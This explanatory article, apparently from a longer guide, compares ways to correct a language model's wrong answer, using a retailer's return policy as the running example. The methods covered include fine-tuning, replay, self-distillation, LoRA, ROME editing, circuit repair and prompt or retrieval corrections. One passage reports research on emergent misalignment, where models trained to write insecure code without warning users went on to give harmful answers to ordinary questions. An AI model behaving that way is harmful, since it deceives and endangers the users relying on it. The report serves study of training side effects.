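Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a line to the results from all their training sets. Learning a set of only known facts was associated with a gain of 7.3 percentage points in test accuracy, and learning a set of only unknown facts was associated with a loss of 8.3 points.

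One explanation that fits the calculation above comes from *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which cites research where newly learned answers became much more likely even in irrelevant contexts. For the retailer, "14" might start to appear in answers about warranties or delivery times. But the experiment taught the model many separate facts, and the retailer has only one, so the damage should be smaller. Stopping early also helps the retailer less than it helped Gekhman and colleagues, because it avoids the harm largely by leaving the new facts unlearned.

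### Facts learned in one direction

A model can learn a correction and still fail to use it when asked for the same fact in reverse. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The models could not name her when asked who directed the film.

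In ordinary training, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training on a sentence that begins with the name therefore raises the probability of the description given the name, but the loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts the name from the description. The retailer's assistant might learn to answer "14 days" for a refurbished laptop but fail when a customer asks, "Which products do I have to return within 14 days?"

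*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two parts of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse, so not every swap is a fair test. If headphones also had a 14-day limit, a correct list of products with that limit would have to include them, and the fact about laptops alone would not be enough to produce it.

The problem persists in models that predict text from left to right. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested training methods that make the model fill in hidden parts of a sentence. These methods can overcome the reversal curse, but only when the training makes the model predict the name. Even then, the network seemed to store the two directions separately, with little sign of a single fact that it could use in both.

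Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared how well Gemini 1.5 Flash used the same information from its weights and from its prompt. They used the celebrity sentences and gave the model four names to choose from for each description. With all the training sentences in its prompt, the model was right almost every time. After ordinary fine-tuning on them, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose names it had learned to produce after other descriptions.

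The difference was smaller when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues built an artificial set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short documents about them. Fine-tuning on these documents did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from other statements. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better overall, but neither method did well when the model had only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

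Gemini 1.5 Flash is no longer a current model, and scoring the probability of fixed options is easier than judging free conversation. But the retailer can use the same comparison. If its assistant can apply the rule from the prompt but not after fine-tuning, the difficulty comes from how fine-tuning changed the weights, and a more capable model might have the same difficulty.

### Narrow training with broad effects

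Fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour that seems unrelated to the examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user could then give harmful answers to ordinary questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They found moderate to high overlap between the changes training made to the network's internal activity on training questions and on test questions. They also tried different training schedules, but no strong run fitted the narrow data equally well with less of the broad effect.

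The retailer's corrections contain nothing harmful, so it has little reason to expect this outcome, but other features of the examples could still spread to the assistant's other replies. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers that left out the reasoning. Its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. If staff had logged each right answer as just "14 days", the assistant could learn to give curt replies to everyone.

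### Mixing in other examples

The most direct way to keep a correct answer from changing is to train on it along with the corrections. Developers do this by mixing earlier training data with the new examples, which is called replay. The retailer doesn't have the supplier's data, but it can collect questions the assistant already answers correctly, about new laptops, refurbished phones and delivery, and add them to the training set with their answers.

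Such examples force the network to use whatever distinguishes a new laptop from a refurbished one. That takes a larger change when the network represents them alike. In the two-answer example, raising "14" to 95% on the logged question while keeping the new-laptop answer fixed requires a change in the weights that is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}$$

where *s* is the similarity. At 0.9 the factor is 2.3, and at 0.99 it is about 7. The larger change may in turn disturb questions that are in neither set, so replay reliably protects only what it rehearses and things the network treats much like it.

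Replay also takes more computation, since the extra examples may outnumber the corrections many times over, and someone has to check that their answers are right. Harmon and colleagues tried averaging the weights of the old and new models, which seems to take less work, but found in tests on three models that it did not reliably reduce forgetting.

### Paraphrases and consequences

Another approach is to write out what a correction implies before training on it. Lampinen and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole training set and asked it to draw conclusions by linking each document to the others. When they added this text to the fine-tuning data, accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose from near zero to about the level the model reached with the training sentences in its prompt. On some other tests, fine-tuning with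 the added text did better than putting the training sentences in the prompt.

The retailer's additions might include the notebook question, with the answer that 20 days is too late, and the question of which products have a 14-day limit. They should also include the 30-day answers for new laptops and refurbished phones. This fits the earlier finding that varied restatements of a fact work better than one repeated sentence.

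The corrections in the log can fit several different rules, so a generating model that is given only the log could produce hundreds of fluent examples of the wrong one. A manager therefore needs to write down the rule and its exceptions first. Generating the text takes computation, and staff should check at least a sample, because any mistakes will become training data.

### Training on the model's own answers

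In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by someone else. In on-policy training, it writes its own answers, and the training makes the good ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two using a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and measured forgetting with six general benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, the on-policy method, improved the new skill while the general scores barely changed. When supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill, the general scores fell substantially, most of all when the new skill was mathematics.

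The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over questions *x* from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original model and the trained model give to an answer *y*. A curve based on *D* explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71% in the language models.

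In the image experiment, a network had to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer, so many sets of answers were equally good. Supervised fine-tuning on the set closest to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from staying close to the original model, which it tends to do because it trains on answers the model already gives.

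This helps the retailer less than it helps someone teaching a skill with many acceptable answers. Any successful fix has to raise the probability of "14" from very low to very high on the corrected questions. Reinforcement learning also requires the assistant to produce "14" sometimes, so that there is something to reward. At a probability of 5%, about one attempt in 20 would be rewarded, but at one in a million, there would be almost no rewards to learn from.

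Self-distillation avoids that problem by putting the right answer in the prompt during training. In Shenfeld and colleagues' 2026 method, one copy of the model, the teacher, is given both the question and a correct example. Another copy, the student, is given only the question and generates a reply. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token of that reply towards the teacher's. After training, the student should behave as if the example were in its prompt.

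The test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to have learned about. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required facts about a disaster without naming it.

| Method | Every detail right | Right on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
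| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

A model trained with self-distillation did nearly as well as one that had the article in its prompt. In another test, a self-distilled model learned three skills one after another and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much of each skill when it moved on to the next.

The method took about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also relies on the model being good at learning from its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better with a 7-billion-weight model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-weight model. The student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. The set of disaster questions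 was not small, since the researchers generated about five times as much question-and-answer text as the articles contained.

A retailer that can only use a supplier's ordinary fine-tuning service could try a simpler version. It would put the return rules in the prompt, let the assistant answer the questions in its usual style, check the replies, and train on them with the rules removed from the prompt. In tests on tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on a teacher's saved answers beat standard fine-tuning but did not match their full method.

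### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits which numbers the training can change. It leaves an existing table of weights *W* frozen and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, *B* and *A* together contain about 65,500. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and estimates that it takes no more memory than a short iPhone video. An adapter works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

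The main benefit for the retailer is being able to undo the change. If the assistant starts giving wrong answers about new laptops, the retailer can remove the adapter and get the original model back exactly. While the adapter is in use, though, it affects the answer to every question. The calculation at the start of this section applies to the weights in *A* and *B* just as it does to any others.

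Changing few weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, either. In the image experiment in *RL's Razor*, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. A model fine-tuned with an adapter therefore needs the same tests as any other fine-tuned model.

### When a small training set is enough

A small training set works best when the model can already do what the operator wants and only has to learn to do it by default. If the assistant can reply in two sentences but usually writes six, a few dozen short replies may be enough. Results from Gekhman and colleagues support this, since training on facts that the model sometimes got right did almost no harm even after 50 passes. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites similar research, in which fine-tuning a model on questions it could probably already answer raised its accuracy and preserved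 earlier knowledge.

The return limit is harder to correct because the model has to learn both a new number and which products it applies to. The retailer has a reasonable chance of success if its examples cover many wordings and include the neighbouring products that keep the 30-day limit. It should decide when to stop training by testing the model on questions outside the training set, including reworded questions and questions about neighbouring products, because the model's answers in the 12 logged cases will look right long before and long after the best stopping point.

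Even a successful fix applies only to one set of weights, so when the supplier replaces the model, the retailer will have to train and test the correction again.

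## Editing single facts and repairing small parts of a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, and the operator has little control over which other answers change. Model editing instead calculates a direct change to a few weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. This requires some idea of where the network stores the fact.

### A layer that works like a lookup

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward module. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward module then processes each token separately. It turns the token's representation into a list of numbers *k*, then multiplies *k* by a table of weights *W*. This can be read as a lookup, where *k* is a key that identifies the subject and *Wk* is a value that contains what the model has learned about it.

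Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers involved in recalling a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the beginnings of 1,000 factual sentences, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___". They ran each one again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the model's internal values from the first run at one token and one layer, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

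Restoring layer 15 at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points, less than half of the lost probability. The feed-forward modules contributed up to 6.6 points at that token, and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers produce facts about a subject once the network has processed the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the position where the network predicts the answer. Because restoring layer 15 at that token recovered only part of the lost probability, recalling a fact seems to depend on other parts of the network too.

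### The ROME edit, step by step

ROME (rank-one model editing) treats the weight matrix *W* as a store of key–value pairs and inserts a new pair, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. Choose a middle layer. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at about the 18th.
2. Compute the key *k*. Run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and average the module's keys at the last token of the name. The average depends less on what came before the name.
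3. Find the target value *v*. With the weights frozen, use gradient descent to search for an output that would make "Paris" the likely answer if it replaced *Wk*. A penalty discourages outputs that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
4. Change the table once:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Here *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current one. *C* is a table estimated from the keys of a sample of Wikipedia text, and it records which directions are common among keys. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the top of the fraction is a table of the same shape as *W*, and the bottom is a single number. (A column times a row has rank one, hence the name.)

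Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, because the bottom of the fraction cancels. For any other key *q*, the output moves by a share *s* of the same difference:

$$W'q = Wq + s\,(v - Wk), \qquad s = \frac{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}q}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Among all changes that produce *v* for *k*, this one disturbs the outputs for the Wikipedia keys least, as measured by squared error.

A simplified example shows what *C* does. Suppose a key has only two numbers, one for "laptop" and one for "refurbished", so that a refurbished laptop has the key (1, 1) and a new laptop has (1, 0). If *C* weighted both numbers equally, an edit to the output for refurbished laptops would change the output for new laptops by half as much. If "laptop" is more common, so that *C* has 9 in the position for "laptop" and 1 in the position for "refurbished", the change for new laptops falls to a tenth of the change for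 refurbished ones. The edit then depends mainly on "refurbished", the less common part of the key. Real keys have thousands of numbers, and none of them simply stands for "refurbished".

### What one edit achieves

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues wrote false facts into models, since a model could not already have learned them. For reliability and generality, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, first on the edited statement and then on rewordings. For locality, they used neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other landmarks in Seattle, and checked that it was still more probable. These are the results for GPT-J:

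| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Only ROME did well on all three. Fine-tuning without the limit also produced the new answer for nearly every neighbour, and fine-tuning with the limit failed on about half of the rewordings.

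An edit works in one direction, so a model needs one edit to change the Space Needle's location and another to change Seattle's best-known landmark. The scoring is also lenient, because a model passes if "Paris" is more probable than "Seattle", even if it would write something else.

### The same edits under realistic testing

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models by simply asking them questions. They selected questions from three public collections that a model got wrong, edited the model to correct one answer at a time, and asked again. Across six editing methods, Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Accuracy ranged from 1.2% for a method called GRACE to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning.

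To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed the test one condition at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in an added memory module.

| Test condition | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
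| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| The model's output ends at a natural stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The test in the third row drops teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a test with teacher forcing gives the model "Wilhelm" before the model predicts "Conrad", even if the model would have started with another name. A real user can't supply the right answer in advance. The test in the fourth row also drops partial credit, which the usual score gives for each matching token.

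The last change causes the largest drop for ROME and fine-tuning. The usual test cuts the output to the length of the right answer, which hides whatever follows. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the day when April Fools' Day ends at noon, but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". A support assistant that wrote "14 days, or 30 with a receipt" would pass the usual test too. Part of the drop comes from models that learned the fact but kept writing after the answer, so limiting reply length might recover some of it.

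The models in this experiment had 7 or 8 billion weights and are now old, but the faults in the tests do not depend on the model. Newer work has started to respond to these faults. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results with and without teacher forcing.

### Consequences that do not follow

An edited model that gives the new answer may still not use the new fact elsewhere. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built six tests of this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince as the brother's sibling. It should also change its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

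The scores cover only edits that had worked on the edited fact itself, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% correct, depending on the model and the kind of fact. Questions that used another name for the same subject caused little trouble. Questions about the logical consequences of an edit were much harder, especially for well-known subjects, which have more facts connected to them. GPT-J edited with ROME answered 53.8% of these correctly for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

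The edits also damaged other facts about the same subject. On the random subjects, LLaMA with 7 billion weights answered 38.9% of questions about these other facts correctly after a ROME edit, though it had answered all of them correctly before. This fits how ROME works, because the key identifies the subject and not the question about it. The optimisation in step 3 has to find a value that changes one property and preserves all the others, and only the "is a" penalty directly protects them. Correcting the return period for refurbished laptops could therefore disturb the answer about their warranty.

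When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights, LLaMA averaged 82.5% on the six tests for random subjects, compared with 48.7% for ROME. These are early models, but *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still finds a significant gap between edited facts and the facts that follow from them. A possible remedy is to train on more than the fact itself. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces new knowledge through stories and questions that take several steps to answer, and reports that the stories helped in every setting it tested. This approach is closer to fine-tuning on paraphrases and consequences than to making a single calculated change to the weights.

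### Many edits in a row

Each edit slightly changes outputs it was not meant to affect. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out that these changes accumulate and that later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones. The ROME formula protects keys from Wikipedia text but not previous edits, because *C* contains nothing about them.

In realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, ROME's success rate after 1,000 sequential edits was 0.1% on all three models they tried. The edited models had lost the earlier corrections and also answered almost all unrelated questions wrong. Fine-tuning did better, with an average success rate of 40.5%.

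*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to growth in the weights. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once, calculates each new edit without accounting for earlier ones, so in the worst case the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that add the keys of past edits to *C* reduce this to logarithmic growth. One of them, AlphaEdit, also confines changes to directions that existing knowledge uses little. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed within 2,000 sequential edits on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, but MEMIT still worked after 10,000 edits made all at once.

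Liu and colleagues therefore derived an update that adds edits one at a time but, apart from rounding errors, gives the same weights as one joint calculation over all of them. (The equivalence is exact only if edits to different layers don't affect one another.) This keeps the weights within a fixed limit. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the edit success rate was 91.3%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000.

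But on the same set of false facts, generality was only 49.0% and locality was 8.8%. Locality had already fallen as low as 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the method prevented a collapse but not the damage to nearby facts. An operator who monitored only the general-knowledge score would have missed almost all of this damage.

For only twelve edits, the evidence is less alarming. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), accuracy on a first edited fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5% after four more edits. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the best method's overall score on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights was 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. For a retailer with one error to correct, accumulated damage matters less than whether the first edit works.

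### Repairing a recurring error in a sparse circuit

Some recurring errors involve faulty reasoning rather than a single wrong fact. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for a small set of weights, which they call a circuit, that contributes to such an error, and they retrain only those weights. Each circuit is made up of single rows from the tables of weights in the feed-forward modules.

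The method collects questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, with minimally corrected versions of the wrong answers. It then freezes the weights and gives each row of weights a switch. Training adjusts the switches to find rows whose removal makes the corrected answers more likely while preserving the answers that were already right.

A fixed corrected answer may not show what goes wrong when the model writes freely, so the next stage uses reinforcement learning. With the chosen rows off, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer earns a reward *r* for a correct result and sound reasoning, and its advantage is

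$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training adjusts the switches to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. The method then switches rows back on if the repair works without removing them. Finally, it fine-tunes the remaining rows, about 1.4–1.5% of the total in the experiments on mixed errors, and leaves all other weights as they were.

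On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% for an ordinary low-rank adapter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 73% to 77%, while the adapter reduced it to 50%. Average scores on eight other benchmarks were unchanged for Qwen and fell from 62.4% to 61.2% for Llama. The choice of rows also seems to matter. With the same switch training on random sets of rows of the same size, the model averaged at most 13.5% on errors where the chosen circuits gave 90–95%.

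The repair figures call for more caution because they were measured on sets that include the training examples. A test on medical questions showed strong reliability but little sign of generality. Accuracy on the repair set rose from 3% to 78.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 81% for Llama, but accuracy on the wider medical benchmark rose by only one point for Qwen and not at all for Llama.

A repair can also work much less well when problems are reworded. One set of problems asked for an average after dropping the lowest value. Switching off the circuit for Qwen's error on these problems raised its accuracy from 4% to 94%, but only from 3% to 16% on reworded versions. Over five such patterns, the average gain on rewordings was 15 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. When Liu and colleagues made five repairs in sequence, no earlier repair lost more than 8 points.

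Removing rows can help if the model is able to reason correctly and something interferes. It can't fix the retailer's error, because the model never learned the return limit. The final fine-tuning could teach the limit, with the usual difficulties of teaching a new fact.

### A correction module on a frozen model

Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, leaves every original weight alone and trains a separate module of 34 million weights. The module reads the last representation *h* of a frozen Gemma model and adjusts the score of every possible next token:

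$$\text{new scores} = \text{old scores} + g\,U f(Dh)$$

*D* compresses *h* to 128 numbers, *f* is a fixed nonlinear function, *U* expands the result to one number per token, and *g* is a learned scaling factor that starts near zero. Training used 83,400 pairs of right and wrong answers, with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities.

On a 60-question exam, the frozen model got 7 questions right. It got 32 right with the module and 50 with a low-rank adapter. Kishore says the module corrected 53.3% of the model's errors, but that is the share of all questions answered correctly (32 of 60). If the model still got the original 7 right with the module, the module fixed 25 of its 53 errors, or 47%.

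The paper states that all 60 exam questions appear word for word in the training data. The exam therefore measures reliability and cannot show whether the module would fix an error it had not seen. As a measure of reliability, the result is rather weak, since the module still failed on 28 questions it had trained on. The module scored 43.3% on a reworded exam, but most of the rewordings only added a phrase such as "Can you answer:" to the same question. For the retailer, this would be like testing the 12 logged questions with "please" added.

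The evidence on side effects is more encouraging. Adding the module did not change the model's scores on two 200-question benchmarks, while the adapter lowered them by 30.5 and 17 percentage points. An unchanged score can still hide new errors if they are offset by new correct answers. The paper attributes the module's result to freezing the model, which keeps training from overwriting what the model learned earlier. Freezing can't be the whole reason, because the adapter also leaves the original weights frozen. So did a variant of the module at an earlier layer, yet the model's general-knowledge score with that variant fell to 13% after a second stage of training.

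### Which edit would express the return policy

The retailer could try to write its correction as a fact for ROME, with "refurbished laptop" as the subject, "return period" as the property and "14 days" as the new value. The key would come from the token "laptop", after attention had added information from "refurbished". The edit would leave the answer for new laptops unchanged only if their key were different enough from this one, as measured by the share *s* in the formula.

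Word order causes a worse problem. A customer may write, "I bought a laptop from you that was refurbished." These models read from left to right, so at "laptop" the network has no information about the condition, and the key is the same as for a new laptop. An edit at that token must either miss this customer or give the wrong limit to people with new laptops. Taking the key from a different token doesn't solve this in general. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, takes the key from the end of a phrase that describes an action, but a customer can still mention the deciding detail after that phrase.

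Unlike a single fact, the policy also has to be applied to each case. To answer the customer whose notebook arrived 20 days ago, the assistant must compare 20 with 14. Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical or numerical knowledge, and the ripple tests give little reason to expect that an edit would lead the model to make this comparison. The retailer could add separate edits for notebooks, each brand and each common phrasing, but 40 product names in three wordings would take 120 edits, which together would still not contain the condition that links them.

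RESCUE's training data could express the condition better by including new laptops and refurbished phones as cases where the model's answers should stay the same. Training data for Kishore's module could include these cases too. With either method, the retailer would need many more examples than the 12 in its log. It would also need access to the network's weights or internal representations, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have.

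## Putting corrections in the prompt or in a searchable store

The retailer can't access the model's weights, but it writes the instructions that the assistant reads before every chat. Adding one sentence to them might correct the error: "Customers can return refurbished laptops within 14 days; the limit for refurbished phones and all new goods is 30 days."

### Why one sentence can do more than 12 examples

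The 12 logged corrections are consistent with at least five rules. This sentence specifies only one of them, and it also covers new laptops and refurbished phones.

The model also doesn't need to learn what any of the words mean. Its pretraining data included many texts in which someone states a rule and then applies it, so it can probably connect "refurbished laptop" with "reconditioned notebook" and work out that 20 days is more than 14. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model usually used information more flexibly when it was in the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same information.

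Pasting the 12 logged questions and answers into the prompt would be a weaker correction. The model would still have to infer the rule from the examples. Because all 12 answers are "14 days", it might also become more likely to give that answer to any question about returns.

### How OpenAI suppressed the goblins

OpenAI has used a prompt instruction to suppress a recurring habit in one of its products. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures frequently in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

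OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

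OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its programming assistant. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The instruction left the habit in the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, for users who want "to let the creatures run free". OpenAI gave no figures for how well the instruction worked and didn't compare it with training on corrected examples.

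The goblins were also easier to correct than the return limit, because GPT-5.5 could already write without them. But even a simple ban can remove legitimate uses of a word, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Three limits of an instruction

An instruction works only while it is in the model's input. The retailer's software can send the page of instructions with every request, but a rule that comes up during a long conversation can be lost. When a conversation outgrows the context window, many systems replace the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may leave the rule out. Sending all the corrections each time also makes every request longer. If the retailer eventually has 500 corrections of 30 tokens each, they will add 15,000 tokens to each request.

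Instructions can also conflict. If the retailer's page already says to quote the standard return period, the new sentence contradicts it for refurbished laptops, and the model can follow only one of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. OpenAI says Astra handles this better, but it is describing its own product.

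The third limit is over-correction, in which a model applies a correction to cases that were already right, such as new laptops.

### When five examples did worse than three

In *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured over-correction by language models asked to repair automatic transcripts of Chinese conversations. In one transcript, the speech recogniser had turned "graduate student union" into "cinema line association".

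The researchers tested each model with and without three worked examples in its prompt, and with and without a memory of names and terms from earlier in the conversation. The table gives the character error rate, which is roughly the percentage of characters someone would have to change to correct the text. The original transcripts had an error rate of 27.94%.

| Model | No memory, no examples | No memory, three examples | Memory, no examples | Memory, three examples |
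|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.40% | 35.50% | 31.76% | 33.00% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.66% | 34.60% | 29.04% | 32.43% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.82% | 30.38% | 29.16% | 30.06% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.61% | 29.16% | 27.36% | 27.32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.47% | 28.02% | 27.26% | 28.89% |

Only five of these 20 results are better than leaving the transcripts alone. Adding three examples increased the error rate in seven of the ten comparisons.

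In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the number of examples, choosing them from ten typical recognition errors. A few examples helped slightly. But with five examples instead of three, the model changed the transcripts much more often, a larger share of its changes made them worse, and the benefit fell sharply.

A likely reason is that every example showed a transcript that needed changing, while most transcripts in the test were better left alone. The retailer's log has the same bias, so if the retailer puts examples in the prompt, it should include some for which "30 days" is correct.

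These were single runs with fairly small models, and nothing suggests that five examples is a general limit. But the result shows that adding accurate corrections to a prompt can make a system worse.

### How a correction store works

A retailer with hundreds of corrections can keep them in a searchable store and insert only the ones that seem relevant. This is a form of retrieval, and it has four steps:

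1. Log the correction. Staff record the question the assistant got wrong, the right answer and preferably the rule behind it.
2. Index it. A program turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Search. When a customer asks something, the program computes an embedding for the question and looks for stored corrections whose embeddings are close to it.
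4. Insert. The program adds the closest matches to the model's input, and the model writes its answer.

Two things have to go right. The search must find the correction, with probability *r*, and the model must then use it properly, with probability *u*. If the model would never get the answer right without the correction, then

$$P(\text{right answer}) = r \times u$$

With both at 0.9, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so almost one affected customer in five still gets the wrong answer.

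A search can also return a correction that doesn't apply. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 questions a day and gets only the 20 about refurbished laptops wrong. With the store, it gets about 4 of those 20 wrong. But if the search also returns the laptop correction for 2% of the other 980 questions, and the model misapplies it in a fifth of those cases, that adds about 4 new errors.

Errors fall from 20 a day to 8, but half of the remaining errors affect customers who would have had the right answer before. Staff who check only refurbished laptops won't see these new errors.

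In general, let *q* be the share of questions that the correction should affect, *f* the rate of false matches on other questions, and *a* the chance that the model misapplies a false match. The correction reduces the total number of errors only if

$$(1-q)\,f\,a < q\,r\,u$$

For the 20 laptop questions in 1,000, this means *f* × *a* must be below about 1.7%. If an error affects only one question in 1,000, the limit is about 0.08%. Rare errors, which are the main reason for having a large store, therefore need the most precise search.

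False matches also become more common as the store grows. If each of 200 corrections has an independent 0.1% chance of turning up for an unrelated question, about 18% of unrelated questions will bring up at least one.

The retailer can require a closer match, which reduces false matches but may also miss a question from a customer who writes "reconditioned notebook". It's often better to reduce the harm from false matches. An entry that contains only "14 days" can lead to a wrong answer when it's retrieved for a question about a new laptop, but an entry with the full rule and its exceptions contains the right answer for both new and refurbished laptops.

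The speech-recognition study kept its memory in a store of this kind. Each entry held a name or term, its variants and the ways the recogniser had mistranscribed it. One speaker mentioned a work called *The Ten Deadly Sins*, which the recogniser transcribed correctly. The model without the memory changed it to *The Missing*, while the model with the memory left it unchanged.

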